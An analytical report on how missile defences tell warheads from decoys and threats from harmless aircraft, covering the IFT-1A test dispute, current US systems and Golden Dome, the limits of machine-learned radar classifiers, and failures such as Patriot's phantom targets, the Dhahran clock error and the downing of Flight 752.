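TRW's program was at the centre of a long dispute over Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A). In June 1997 a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and various decoys, without trying to hit them. The sensor observed the objects for tens of seconds and sent its data to the ground, where TRW later ran the program on the data. In two reports that August, Boeing and TRW told the government that the program had picked out the mock warhead. They called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent".

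The description "excellent" overstated the sensor's performance. Its detectors ran 20 to 30% hotter than intended, its power supply added electrical noise, and it often registered objects that did not exist. A Boeing engineer had to track the real objects by hand.

By then Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired in March 1996, was already suing the company. She had told TRW that a planned addition to the program could not extract the features it was supposed to, and had demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW removed the addition before the flight, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory to run it. Schwartz later widened her suit to allege that TRW had also misrepresented the main program and its results in IFT-1A, including by leaving out the last seconds of data because the program chose a decoy during them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts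 Institute of Technology, went further in a 2000 letter to the White House, arguing that the flight data showed simple decoys would defeat the kill vehicle.

TRW's analysis had indeed used only about a third of the signals, as the contractors disclosed in writing in April 1998. Most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the program would have kept losing its tracks. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving them out, but a real interceptor might have the same problem.

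The explanations for the missing final seconds are weaker. A review team said that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that several seconds were missing from before that point. Boeing said that the images had blurred as the sensor flew past, but GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred data. When the contractors analysed a few more seconds, one decoy rose in the ranking, although the mock warhead stayed first. After the flight, TRW also changed the model that generated its reference data, which strengthened the mock warhead's position. The change may have been a legitimate correction, but the match is less convincing because TRW made it after seeing the flight data.

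Two groups reviewed the program. Nichols Research, a contractor that already advised the project office, tested it on 48 simulated attacks, and it met Boeing's requirement in 45. But Nichols gave it perfectly accurate data on how the warhead and decoys would look, and the simulated decoys were simpler than the ones in IFT-1A. Nichols never ran the program on the flight data, citing a lack of resources, though its engineers told GAO that the work would take two weeks once they had all the information.

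A criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the Pentagon's missile defence office asked the Phase One Engineering Team, five scientists from federally funded research centres, for a second review. They wrote their own version of the program's main functions and got essentially the same results as TRW, but they used the same third of the data, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and built their reference data from TRW's simulations. The review was a fair check of TRW's calculations, but it could not show whether the omitted data would have changed the results.

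GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. It also found that the contractors had disclosed the main problems to the project office, which counts against the charge of concealment, although some written disclosures came months late. The Justice Department relied mainly on the two reviews when it declined to join Schwartz's suit in 1999. Boeing's kill vehicle lost to a rival from Raytheon, and the Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's in 2000.

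Even a clear success would have shown little about how TRW's program would perform in a real attack, because TRW knew which objects were on the rocket. Both review groups found that the program depended heavily on such knowledge. The Phase One team considered the program fragile and expected it to succeed in the next planned test only if the objects deployed as predicted, which had not happened in some earlier flights.

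### The current American system

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that now defends the United States against ICBMs, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Their kill vehicles still compare sensor data with pre-programmed information about the warhead's expected appearance. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Any decoys in those tests were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. The Society concluded that telling warheads from decoys remains an unsolved problem, and that for the next 15 years the system cannot be expected to defend reliably against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles.

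In its 2025 fiscal year report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) credits the system only with a demonstrated ability to stop "a small number" of missiles with "simple countermeasures", if all the supporting sensors are available. DOT&E has warned since 2021 that adversaries are developing missiles faster than the United States is developing the targets and computer models for its tests. In the previous year's edition of the report, it judged the models inadequate for operational assessments. Outdated models are a particular problem for telling warheads from decoys, because they test the software on objects its designers already expected.

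The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, is more optimistic. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency disputed the conclusions of the first edition of the physicists' study. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency had upgraded discrimination in the existing system to deal with "more complex threats with countermeasures" (Collins, 2026). He also said that the military had accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, which can observe objects for much of their flight, and that new software had improved the radar's discrimination. Collins called a trial of object-classification software on an older early-warning radar "a huge success", and plans to install the software at all the sites with such radars.

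These improvements came after the physicists' study, which described the Alaskan radar as still under construction, but the public test results are limited. In June 2025 the radar tracked a target resembling an ICBM and passed on the data, but the intercept was only simulated. A stronger result came in February 2024, when an Aegis ship picked out and hit a medium-range missile that carried countermeasures. DOT&E does not describe those countermeasures publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they resembled the warhead or how much information about them the crew and software had beforehand. The American Physical Society also points out that the Alaskan radar uses a longer wavelength than the radars that independent studies had recommended, so it resolves less detail.

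### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome. It is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from major powers as well as smaller states (Moric, *Dome of Delusion*, 2025). Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told senators in April 2026 that it would cost an estimated $183 billion and have a first operational capability by the summer of 2028. He said the greatest challenge was organisational rather than technical (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

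That is hard to reconcile with the agency's own schedule for discrimination. Collins plans to launch two prototypes of a satellite sensor in 2029 to tell lethal objects from harmless ones, and to deliver a new interceptor in 2030, both after the 2028 goal. The new interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, which lets the defence attack more of the objects that might be warheads but does not identify which of them are. SmallSat News' *GAO Report Warns of Technological and Schedule Risks in SDA Missile Tracking* (2026) reports that government auditors also found the Space Development Agency was overestimating the readiness of critical technology for its missile-tracking satellites.

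Supporters of missile defence often cite its record in the Middle East, where Collins credits his agency's systems with saving thousands of lives. That record is relevant to tracking and to coordinating different weapons. It is much weaker evidence about telling warheads from decoys, because Iron Dome, Patriot and several of the other systems used there intercept inside the atmosphere, where light decoys don't work.

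Golden Dome could avoid the decoy problem by hitting missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release warheads or decoys. The executive order calls for interceptors in orbit that could do this. In *Golden Dome*, Frederick Lamb (2026), a physicist who chaired the American Physical Society's study, allows 30 seconds to detect a launch, 15 to calculate the rocket's path and 30 to determine whether it is an attacking ICBM, a test or a space launch. The interceptor then has 45 to 75 seconds to reach the rocket. Distinguishing an attack from a space launch is also a classification problem, and Lamb warns that such short decision times would require extensive automation and raise the risk of a serious mistake in a crisis. If the orbiting interceptors instead attacked warheads after their release, he argues, the discrimination problem would return and the system would merely cost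 more.

### A wasted interceptor and a missed warhead

An existing interceptor costs about $70 million, and one nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large city. If a government values each life at $10 million, the loss from missing that warhead is about 140,000 times the cost of a wasted interceptor. On these figures, the threshold for calling an object a warhead should be extremely low, and money alone would almost never justify holding fire.

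False alarms are harmful because they use up a limited supply of interceptors. The American Physical Society expects the defence to fire four or five interceptors at each object that it cannot rule out as a warhead, so 44 interceptors would be enough for only eight to 11 objects. Suppose that each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting its target, as in the tests, and that misses are independent. Four interceptors would have a 96% chance of destroying a lone warhead, and 40 would remain in reserve. If the warhead were one of 44 equally suspicious objects, the defence could fire only one interceptor at each. The chance of destroying the warhead would fall to 55%, and no interceptors would be left for a second missile.

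If software could rule out half of the 44 objects, two interceptors could go to each of the remaining 22. This would raise the chance of a hit to 80%, provided that the warhead is among them. If the software sometimes discards the warhead, the overall chance is 80% multiplied by the probability that it does not. Screening therefore improves the odds against this one missile only if the software discards the warhead less than about 31% of the time. Discarding half the objects at random would lose the warhead 50% of the time, so the software has to do better than chance. With faulty reference data it can do worse, as in the brightness example, and firing more interceptors at the remaining objects would not help once the warhead has been discarded.

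A defence could save interceptors by shooting, checking the result and shooting again only if the warhead survived. The check also requires telling warheads from decoys, because a system that mistakes a destroyed decoy for a destroyed warhead will stop firing too soon. According to the American Physical Society, the United States has never tested its homeland system by firing in stages.

A mistaken launch of a space-based interceptor could do far more harm than the loss of the interceptor. To hit a North Korean missile while its engines are burning, the defence would often have to fire over Chinese territory, and kill vehicles that missed would come down in China or Russia. If the rocket turned out to be carrying a satellite, the United States would have to explain its mistake to China and Russia, both nuclear powers.

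## Machine-learned classifiers and unfamiliar targets

Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules by hand. With machine learning, they instead collect labelled examples of radar data, and a training program finds the patterns that separate one label from another. These classifiers often label more than 90% of test targets correctly when the training data included those types of target. With unfamiliar types, accuracy can fall far below 50%, and the software may give no warning.

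### From radar data to a score

One common input is a range profile, a list of echo strengths at successive distances along the radar's line of sight. Range profiles rely on very short radar pulses, which were still in development in 1993. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) explain in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* that the profile changes with the viewing angle. A 200-metre ship seen end-on covers about 200 metres of the profile. Seen from 60 degrees off the bow, it covers little more than half of that and can look like a shorter ship. When the researchers gave a network the viewing angle, its accuracy in identifying which of 100 ships had produced a single measured profile rose from 64% to 74%.

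Another input is the micro-Doppler signature, the small frequency shifts that moving parts add to an echo. For a rotor blade, the largest shift is

*2 × speed of the blade tip / radar wavelength*

A blade 12 cm long that turns 80 times a second has a tip speed of about 60 metres a second, so it shifts a 3.5-gigahertz signal by up to 1,400 hertz. A bird flaps its wings only a few times a second, which produces a much slower and weaker pattern. Classifiers can also use the track history (the sequence of speeds, heights, turns and climbs).

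Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *AirGuard*, describe a typical network, which uses signals from mobile-phone base stations to tell drones from birds. It takes two images of an eighth of a second of radar data, one showing the micro-Doppler signature and one the range profile. Layers of filters with about 150,000 adjustable numbers, called weights, reduce the images to two raw outputs, one for "drone" and one for "bird". A formula called softmax then converts the outputs into scores:

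*score for drone = e^(drone output) / (e^(drone output) + e^(bird output))*

With raw outputs of 3 for drone and 0 for bird, the scores are about 0.95 and 0.05. The two scores always add up to 1, so the network cannot give a low score to both labels, even if the object is a balloon.

During training, a program calculates a penalty for each example, equal to the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If the example is a drone, a drone score of 0.95 gives a penalty of about 0.05, and a score of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 3. The program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the average penalty. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. Engineers then choose a threshold, such as 0.8, above which the system treats an object as a drone. This choice trades false alarms against missed threats, as it does in a hand-written classifier.

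### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar types

Luo and colleagues simulated 3,600 flights by six types of drone and nine types of bird, and made 66 noisy copies of each. The network labelled 99.4% of the test images correctly on average, and 98.5% of those in which the noise was stronger than the signal. These figures probably overstate its accuracy on new flights, because the researchers seem to have divided the individual images at random between training and testing. If so, nearly every test image had noisy copies of the same flight in the training data.

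In a more informative test, the network trained on only some of the types and then classified images of all 15. The table gives the share of images the network labelled "drone". An asterisk marks a type in the training data.

| Object | Training on two quadcopters and two birds | Training on three varied drones and three birds |
|---|---|---|
| Large eight-rotor craft | 4.5% | 99.7%* |
| Six-rotor drone | 66.8% | 99.2%* |
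| DJI Mini 2 (quadcopter) | 99.9%* | 96.2% |
| DJI Avata (quadcopter) | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| Parrot | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Seagull | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| Owl | 2.1% | 6.1% |

After training only on quadcopters, the network labelled the eight-rotor craft, by far the largest drone in the set, as a bird more than 95% of the time. An air defence unit would count each of those errors as a missed threat. More varied training data solved that problem, but the network then missed almost 12% of the Avata images, even though it had trained on another quadcopter. Training data therefore needs variety within each type of drone as well as among types.

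In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) simulated 500 tracks for each of eight target classes, including air-to-air missiles, fighters, bombers and airliners. Three learned classifiers each labelled every second of a track, and another program combined their labels with those from earlier seconds. The combined system was right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for the best single classifier. It labelled more than 95% of the missile tracks correctly from the first second.

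However, the simulation made missiles easy to recognise. Its missiles always climbed at 100 metres a second or more, while its airliners never climbed faster than 40. A real air-to-air missile can also fly level or dive. The simulated airliners and bombers both flew at 150 to 200 knots, which for an airliner is closer to landing speed than to cruising speed. The classifiers naturally confused the two, so the researchers let the system answer "bomber or airliner" and counted that as correct for either. A missile crew needs to know which it is, so the 88% figure overstates how useful the system would be to them.

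Moderate random measurement errors reduced accuracy only slightly, from 87.5% to 85.9%, but the highest noise level reduced it to 72.6%. The researchers added a separate random error to each measurement, and some of these errors cancel out over time. But a misaligned radar shifts all its measurements in the same direction, so combining more of them would not cancel the error.

*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested a network on simulated range profiles of 12 aircraft types, in which noise and jamming partly obscured the targets. The network labelled about 94% of the profiles correctly, and at least 89% for each type. It also labelled about 96% of measured profiles correctly, but that task was easier because there were only three classes to choose from.

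### Scarce examples and misleading tests

The simulations of drones, birds and aircraft described above used 200 to 500 flights per type. Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the 2003 campaign in Iraq. Militaries have recorded other attacks since, but Bhutia and colleagues note that security concerns usually keep combat data from the public. They also note that researchers in this field have no common dataset for comparing their methods.

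Measured data are also expensive. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) point out in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* that the cost multiplies with every additional target, viewing angle and operating condition. Like many others, they fill gaps in their measured data with simulated radar images, which do not fully match measured ones.

The mismatch can greatly affect accuracy. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reviews attempts to train automatic target recognition (ATR) classifiers largely on simulated radar images and test them on measured ones. Accuracy ranged from 55% to almost 95%. One method that had reached almost 95% fell to 66% when other researchers tried it in a slightly less favourable setting. Most of the images showed military vehicles and came from well-studied public datasets. Simulating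 an enemy missile that nobody has been able to inspect is presumably harder.

Even measured data can give misleading results. Brient and colleagues gave networks sequences of profiles of the same 100 ships. The best network identified 65% of the sequences correctly without the viewing angles and 96% with them. The improvement was surprisingly large given that many of the ships were nearly identical in size. The researchers suspect that the network used the angle itself as a clue to the ship's identity, because the radar had observed different ships from different ranges of angles. On a second dataset with more even coverage of the angles, accuracy rose only from 80% to 91%.

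An air defence classifier could pick up a similar shortcut. Suppose every missile in its training data was launched out to sea from the same site at one test range. A network could score almost perfectly by recognising the direction of flight or the clutter around the range, without using anything about the missile itself. Setting aside some of the data for testing, as is usual, would not reveal the problem, because those flights would have the same direction and surroundings.

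Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted in a Brookings article, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data developers use to build and test their systems. The article draws a parallel with Patriot in 2003, whose hand-written rules also met conditions that its designers had not expected. An enemy may also try to make its weapons look harmless to a classifier.

### When a score of 0.9 is right less than 90% of the time

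A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Suppose it gives 1,000 tracks a missile score of 0.9. If it is well calibrated, about 900 of them are missiles and 100 are not. If only 700 are missiles, the classifier is overconfident, and a crew that trusted its scores would face three times as many false alarms as it expected.

Engineers can correct a classifier's overconfidence by testing it on labelled examples and rescaling its scores to match how often it was right. If objects with a score of 0.9 turn out to be missiles 70% of the time, the software can display 0.7 instead. But the correction is reliable only while conditions resemble those in which the engineers collected the examples.

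*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly calibration can fail. Over less than three days, a coastal radar in China recorded echoes from two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and the sea surface, and the researchers added one simulated target. They trained a network on one recording of about a minute, then tested it on 70 others made at different hours and in different sea conditions. They repeated this with eight training recordings.

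For each test recording, the researchers estimated the network's error rate from its average score, assuming the scores were well calibrated, so an average score of 0.95 would imply an error rate of 5%. In the simplest task, deciding whether a target was present, these estimates were off by an average of 32 percentage points, with equal weight given to recordings with low and high true error rates. With five classes, they were off by 38 points. The scores greatly understated the network's errors where it did worst. The radar and site were the same throughout, but the sea conditions and ships were different.

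The researchers propose a better warning method, which compares the network's mix of answers with the mix of labels in its training data. If 10% of training examples contained targets and the network now reports targets in 40% of cases, something has probably gone wrong. The method reduced the average error of the estimates to about 2 points in the simplest task. It would be less suitable for air defence, because the mix of objects in the sky can change suddenly. In a raid, even a perfect classifier would report far more missiles than usual, and the method would wrongly indicate that it was failing.

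A changing mix also affects what a score means. Suppose engineers train a network on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and that its scores are perfectly calibrated on such a mixture. A missile score of 0.9 then means that missiles produce such measurements nine times as often as aircraft do. In Iraq in 2003, there were about 4,560 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile. The probability that an object with this score was a missile would be

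*9 / (9 + 4,560) ≈ 0.2%*

In a raid with 100 missiles and ten friendly aircraft, the same score would mean a probability of about 99% that the object is a missile. The network has made no error in either case, because its score measures only how closely the object resembles a missile. The software can adjust the score for current conditions, but like Ralston's adjustable threshold, the adjustment relies on someone's estimate of how common missiles are.

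### Letting the software answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition allows a classifier to reject objects that do not belong to any type in its training data. Out-of-distribution detection is broader because it flags any input unlike the training data, including a known type of aircraft in weather the training data did not cover. Both methods usually score how similar an input is to the training data and label it "unknown" if the score is below a threshold.

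The simplest measure of familiarity is the classifier's own top score, but Flynn and colleagues note that networks tend to be overconfident about types they have not been trained on. To address this, they include "confusers", objects that the system should reject, in the training data. They train the network to respond to a confuser with equal scores for every label and weak signals in its last internal layer. At test time, the software averages the strength of these signals over up to 25 separately trained networks and rejects the object if the average is too low. They test the method on confusers that were not in the training data.

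The rejection threshold was set to maximise the difference between the share of confusers rejected and the share of real targets rejected. This is reasonable for a laboratory comparison, but it is best only if confusers and real targets are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally harmful, and neither condition is likely to hold in air defence.

Some methods for rejecting unfamiliar targets barely work. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) trained a network on simulated signatures of two quadcopters, a fixed-wing drone and a bird. They then tested it on those types and two new ones, a racing drone and a six-rotor drone. The best version labelled 91% of the familiar objects correctly, but its AUROC for detecting the new types was only 0.557. AUROC is the probability that the software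 rates a randomly chosen new object as less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. In another test, with only the racing drone held back, the same method scored 0.245, which means it usually rated the new drone as more familiar than the types it was trained on.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on a different result. When their software grouped the unfamiliar objects by similarity, the groups matched the two new types almost perfectly. That could help analysts catalogue new drones after an attack, but it is less useful during one, because the software must first identify a drone as unfamiliar.

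Even a much better detector would have to trade false rejections of known types against missed detections of new ones. Suppose its AUROC is 0.9 and the familiarity measurements of known and new types follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of targets of known types would still accept about 43% of targets of new types as familiar. Lowering that 43% to 5% would mean rejecting about 43% of targets of known types, so in a raid of 100 missiles of a known type, about 43 would be labelled "unknown".

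If the firing rules make the system hold fire on unknown objects, those 43 missiles become missed threats unless the crew steps in, as does every missile of a new type that the software correctly rejects as unknown. Firing on unknown objects would endanger unusual friendly aircraft. Referring each case to the crew avoids both problems only when there is time, and a crew could not check 43 tracks one by one during a raid.

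Unknown objects that closely resemble known ones are especially hard to reject. In experiments with images of aircraft, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found that a method relying on the classifier's top score had a high-confidence false acceptance rate of 87% for unknown types. Requiring objects to pass four further checks before being accepted as a known type cut the rate to 24%, and a refined version cut it to 7%. The experiments did not use radar data, but the problem matters for air defence because new missiles are often modified versions of old ones.

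A classifier can still be accurate on unfamiliar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested an out-of-distribution detector on radar images of vehicles. The detector flagged most of the images in one simulated set, but the classifier labelled that set accurately. It flagged fewer images in a measured set on which the classifier did worse. A detector like this could interrupt a crew unnecessarily and also fail to warn them of classification errors.

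### Learned software in military service

Patriot and Aegis run on traditional IF-THEN rules, according to a 2026 policy paper by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. ARI contrasts this with neural networks, which it says are not deterministic. That is slightly misleading, since a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output every time it receives the same input. The important difference is that nobody wrote the network's rules, so engineers cannot read them to find out where the network will fail.

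ARI's main example of learned software in military use is Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and identifies objects in drone video for analysts and strike planners. ARI cites press reports that American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to choose targets faster. Maven does not classify radar tracks for an air defence battery.

Air defence units could also use machine learning for battle management, which includes deciding which battery should fire at which track. Such software may leave the method of labelling tracks unchanged, so an announcement of "AI" in air defence does not necessarily mean that a neural network is used to identify missiles. A poor choice of battery may waste an interceptor or let a missile through, while a wrong label can also lead to the death of a friendly crew.

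ARI reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has called for the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed", but this general instruction doesn't show that any particular air defence system uses a learned classifier. Research funding shows interest in these classifiers, but it doesn't show that they are in use either. India's Aeronautical Development Agency paid for Bhutia and colleagues' study of missiles and aircraft, and Brient and Kassab work for Thales, which makes air defence radars.

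Vendors' accuracy figures need particular care. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up that wins a public contract for a drone-detecting radar because its network scored best in urban and rural tests. The buyers assume that the accuracy will hold everywhere, and a security officer later relies on the radar to protect an event in a cluttered city. Luo and colleagues' results show how far accuracy could fall on an unfamiliar target. The same network design recognised the eight-rotor craft 99.9% of the time after training on every type, but 4.5% of the time after training on two quadcopters and two birds. A buyer could detect such a drop before signing a contract by testing each bidder's software on measured flights of types the bidder has never had access to.

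## False tracks, software faults and failed friend-or-foe signals

A classifier can apply its rules correctly and still give a wrong label if the radar reports an object that does not exist or places a real one in the wrong part of the sky. Patriot made both kinds of error in less than six weeks during the 1991 Gulf War. Batteries fired at missiles that did not exist, and later one battery failed to fire at a missile that killed 28 soldiers.

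### The phantom missiles of January 1991

A radar calculates an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving the echo:

*distance = speed of light × delay / 2*

The formula divides by two because the pulse travels out and back. A signal that arrives 0.4 milliseconds after a pulse looks like an echo from 60 km away, even if it came from a transmitter behind the radar, unless the equipment detects that it is foreign.

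Patriot sometimes processed such signals as if they were echoes, because they could enter through the back of the radar and the software had flaws. An Army official disclosed in 1992 that the signals had come from airborne warning aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars, communications systems and test equipment. The US Department of Defense later searched the wartime records and counted 20 false targets on Patriot radars. The first appeared on 18 January 1991, two days before the first real ballistic missile attack on the Kuwait theatre. The batteries fired at only some of the false targets, launching 22 missiles by one account and 24 by another.

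At first, the computers ran engagements automatically, and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. The units later switched to manual mode, while technicians changed the software and fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars. The Department found no engagements of false targets after 23 January and presumed the repairs were the reason. Manual mode may also have helped by preventing shots, although it could not have prevented false tracks.

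Hardly anyone noticed the errors during the war. The Army credited a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, with intercepting a Scud on 18 January. Witnesses reported three explosions, which one chronology attributes to a friendly aircraft dropping its bombs in a jettison area. A reconnaissance vehicle searched for chemical agents and found none. The Department found only one record from the time that correctly called the reported attack a mistake. Combat records may understate false alarms, because a crew that fires at nothing and hears an explosion can easily count the shot as a success.

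The Department also found at least 60 false Scud warnings that did not come from Patriot. It thought most began when people misread satellite detections of heat, which can come from exploding bombs or flares as well as missiles. The 250 staff of one army hospital sat in chemical suits for two hours after a radar apparently misidentified returning B-52 bombers as Scuds. These false warnings exhausted and frightened people but did not lead to any launches.

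### Postol's ghost-target hypothesis

Patriot crews saw phantom missiles again during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot unit and described screens showing incoming ballistic missiles that either did not exist or were American aircraft. In one command post, he saw a representative of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, run in shouting at the crew not to shoot. His account is eyewitness evidence of false tracks, but it doesn't establish what caused them.

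In 2004 Theodore Postol, the physicist who had disputed the results of IFT-1A, suggested that neighbouring Patriot radars had interfered with each other. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considers two similar radars tracking the same aircraft in the same operating mode. The first radar receives the echo of its own pulse, and then the second radar's pulse, which has also bounced off the aircraft. If the first radar treats both as its own, it reports an extra object behind the aircraft:

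*extra distance = (speed of light × difference in pulse timing + difference in path length) / 2*

In Postol's example, a delay of 0.1 milliseconds would put the ghost about 15 km beyond the aircraft on the same line of sight, so it would also appear higher. An aircraft 30 km from the radar and 9 km up would have a ghost 45 km away and 13.5 km up. The ghost's apparent speed depends on how the delay changes. If the delay shrank by five microseconds every second, the ghost would approach the radar 750 metres a second faster than the aircraft did. Postol argues that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile, in which case even a classifier with excellent rules would misclassify it.

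The mechanism is physically possible, and some jammers deliberately create false targets in a similar way. Postol inferred that it operated in Iraq, but he estimated where the batteries were and had no recordings of the signals their radars received. Radars can also vary their pulses to reject a neighbour's signals, and Postol did not show that Patriot lacked this protection. The events of 1991 make his explanation more plausible, since Patriot had already processed other transmitters' signals as echoes. Engineers could test it by switching off one of two neighbouring radars and checking whether the false targets disappear from the other's screen.

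The hypothesis would explain some errors better than others. A ghost appears some distance from the aircraft and on a ballistic path, so the hypothesis does not readily explain why a battery mistook a Tornado itself for an anti-radiation missile in 2003.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there was running but never engaged the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces this missed threat to the way the computer handled time.

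After the radar detected an object with a Scud's characteristics, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The software then processed signals only from a small window around that point, called the range gate, and filtered out everything else. If it found an object inside the window, it confirmed the object as a Scud.

The computer kept time as a whole number of tenths of a second since it was switched on. To calculate with that number, it had to convert it into seconds. In binary, one tenth is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers had to cut it short. As Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, this truncation made the error proportional to the time on the clock. Each tenth of a second came out about 95 billionths of a second too short. In 100 hours there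 are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error was:

*3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds*

The table shows how the error grew. The first three columns are from GAO. The last column is extrapolated from a measurement by Israeli crews, who found that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a share of the window |
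|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

A shift of 50% puts the missile at the edge of the window, where the system can no longer track it. The figures imply a window about 275 metres across, so after 100 hours the Scud was well outside it. GAO's distances are based on a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, faster than the 3,750 miles an hour (1,680 metres a second) that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud. At the lower speed the shift would have been about 575 metres, and the Scud would still have been well outside the window.

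GAO's account does not explain why the timing error affected the prediction. A prediction depends on the interval between two times, so an error shared by both would cancel out. For the full third of a second to matter, the software must have treated the two times differently, perhaps by converting one more precisely than the other.

The Army knew about the fault before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February, and the Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long was too long. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery continuously for eight hours or more. Patriot's designers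 had built it for Europe, where it would move every few hours and fire at aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The corrected software arrived there on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The journal article *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to a disconnect between Patriot's users and its software developers, and argues that specialists gave the correction low priority because they thought such long running times unlikely. GAO's dates only partly support this. The Army released the correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data, and officials blamed the remaining delay on wartime transport. The vague warning is harder to excuse. A shift of 20% in eight hours means 50% in 20 hours, but nobody at the project office had done that calculation. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and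 reset the clock, so an order to restart every few hours would have kept the shift small until the new software arrived.

With a correct clock, the battery could have fired but might still have missed. The Register reports that later analysis cut the estimated share of Scuds destroyed by Patriot from 40–50% to 5–10%.

### The misaligned radar and Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1, a mobile short-range air defence system, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces were expecting retaliation.

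Iran's final accident report, of March 2021, put the unit's alignment 105 degrees away from true north and blamed human error. The interim report had given 107 degrees, as Binnie noted in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*. With this fault, a radar can measure an aircraft's distance, height and speed correctly while showing every direction wrongly. World of Aviation quotes the interim report's figures for the airliner's heading. It was flying at 309 degrees, or roughly north-west, but the system showed 56 degrees, roughly north-east:

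*309 + 107 = 416, and 416 − 360 = 56*

The airliner was approaching from the airport, to the south-east of the unit, but on the operator's display it would have seemed to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator apparently took it for a cruise missile.

According to Iran, the operator classed the target as a threat at 06:13:56 and tried to notify a coordination centre 23 seconds later. The centre's recordings contain no such message. The operator fired after another 20 seconds without an answer and launched a second missile 30 seconds later. Under the procedures quoted by World of Aviation, an operator who could not reach the centre was not authorised to fire without an order.

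The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the operator probably failed to align the unit and misidentified the airliner. But the Canadian team, which also had classified intelligence, concluded that the misalignment alone should not have led to a shootdown. Nine airliners had left the same airport earlier that morning, four of them after 04:54, when Iran says the crew moved the unit. If the unit was already misaligned, those four probably also appeared to come from the wrong direction. The report adds that directions from the command post would probably not have matched the unit's display. Checking the position of a single known airliner should have exposed an error as large as 105 degrees.

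Other evidence indicated that the target was harmless. The airliner was climbing normally along a routine route, and a misaligned compass would not have hidden its height or speed. The military had also approved the flight before it started its engines, which was the only one of Iran's precautions that applied to Flight 752. That approval could protect the aircraft only if someone matched it to the track on the operator's screen, and the false direction would have made that harder.

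Three days after the shootdown, an Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The official timeline shows 43 seconds between the threat label and the first launch. Missile experts told Canadian government investigators that the operator could probably have stopped a missile in flight by ending its radar guidance.

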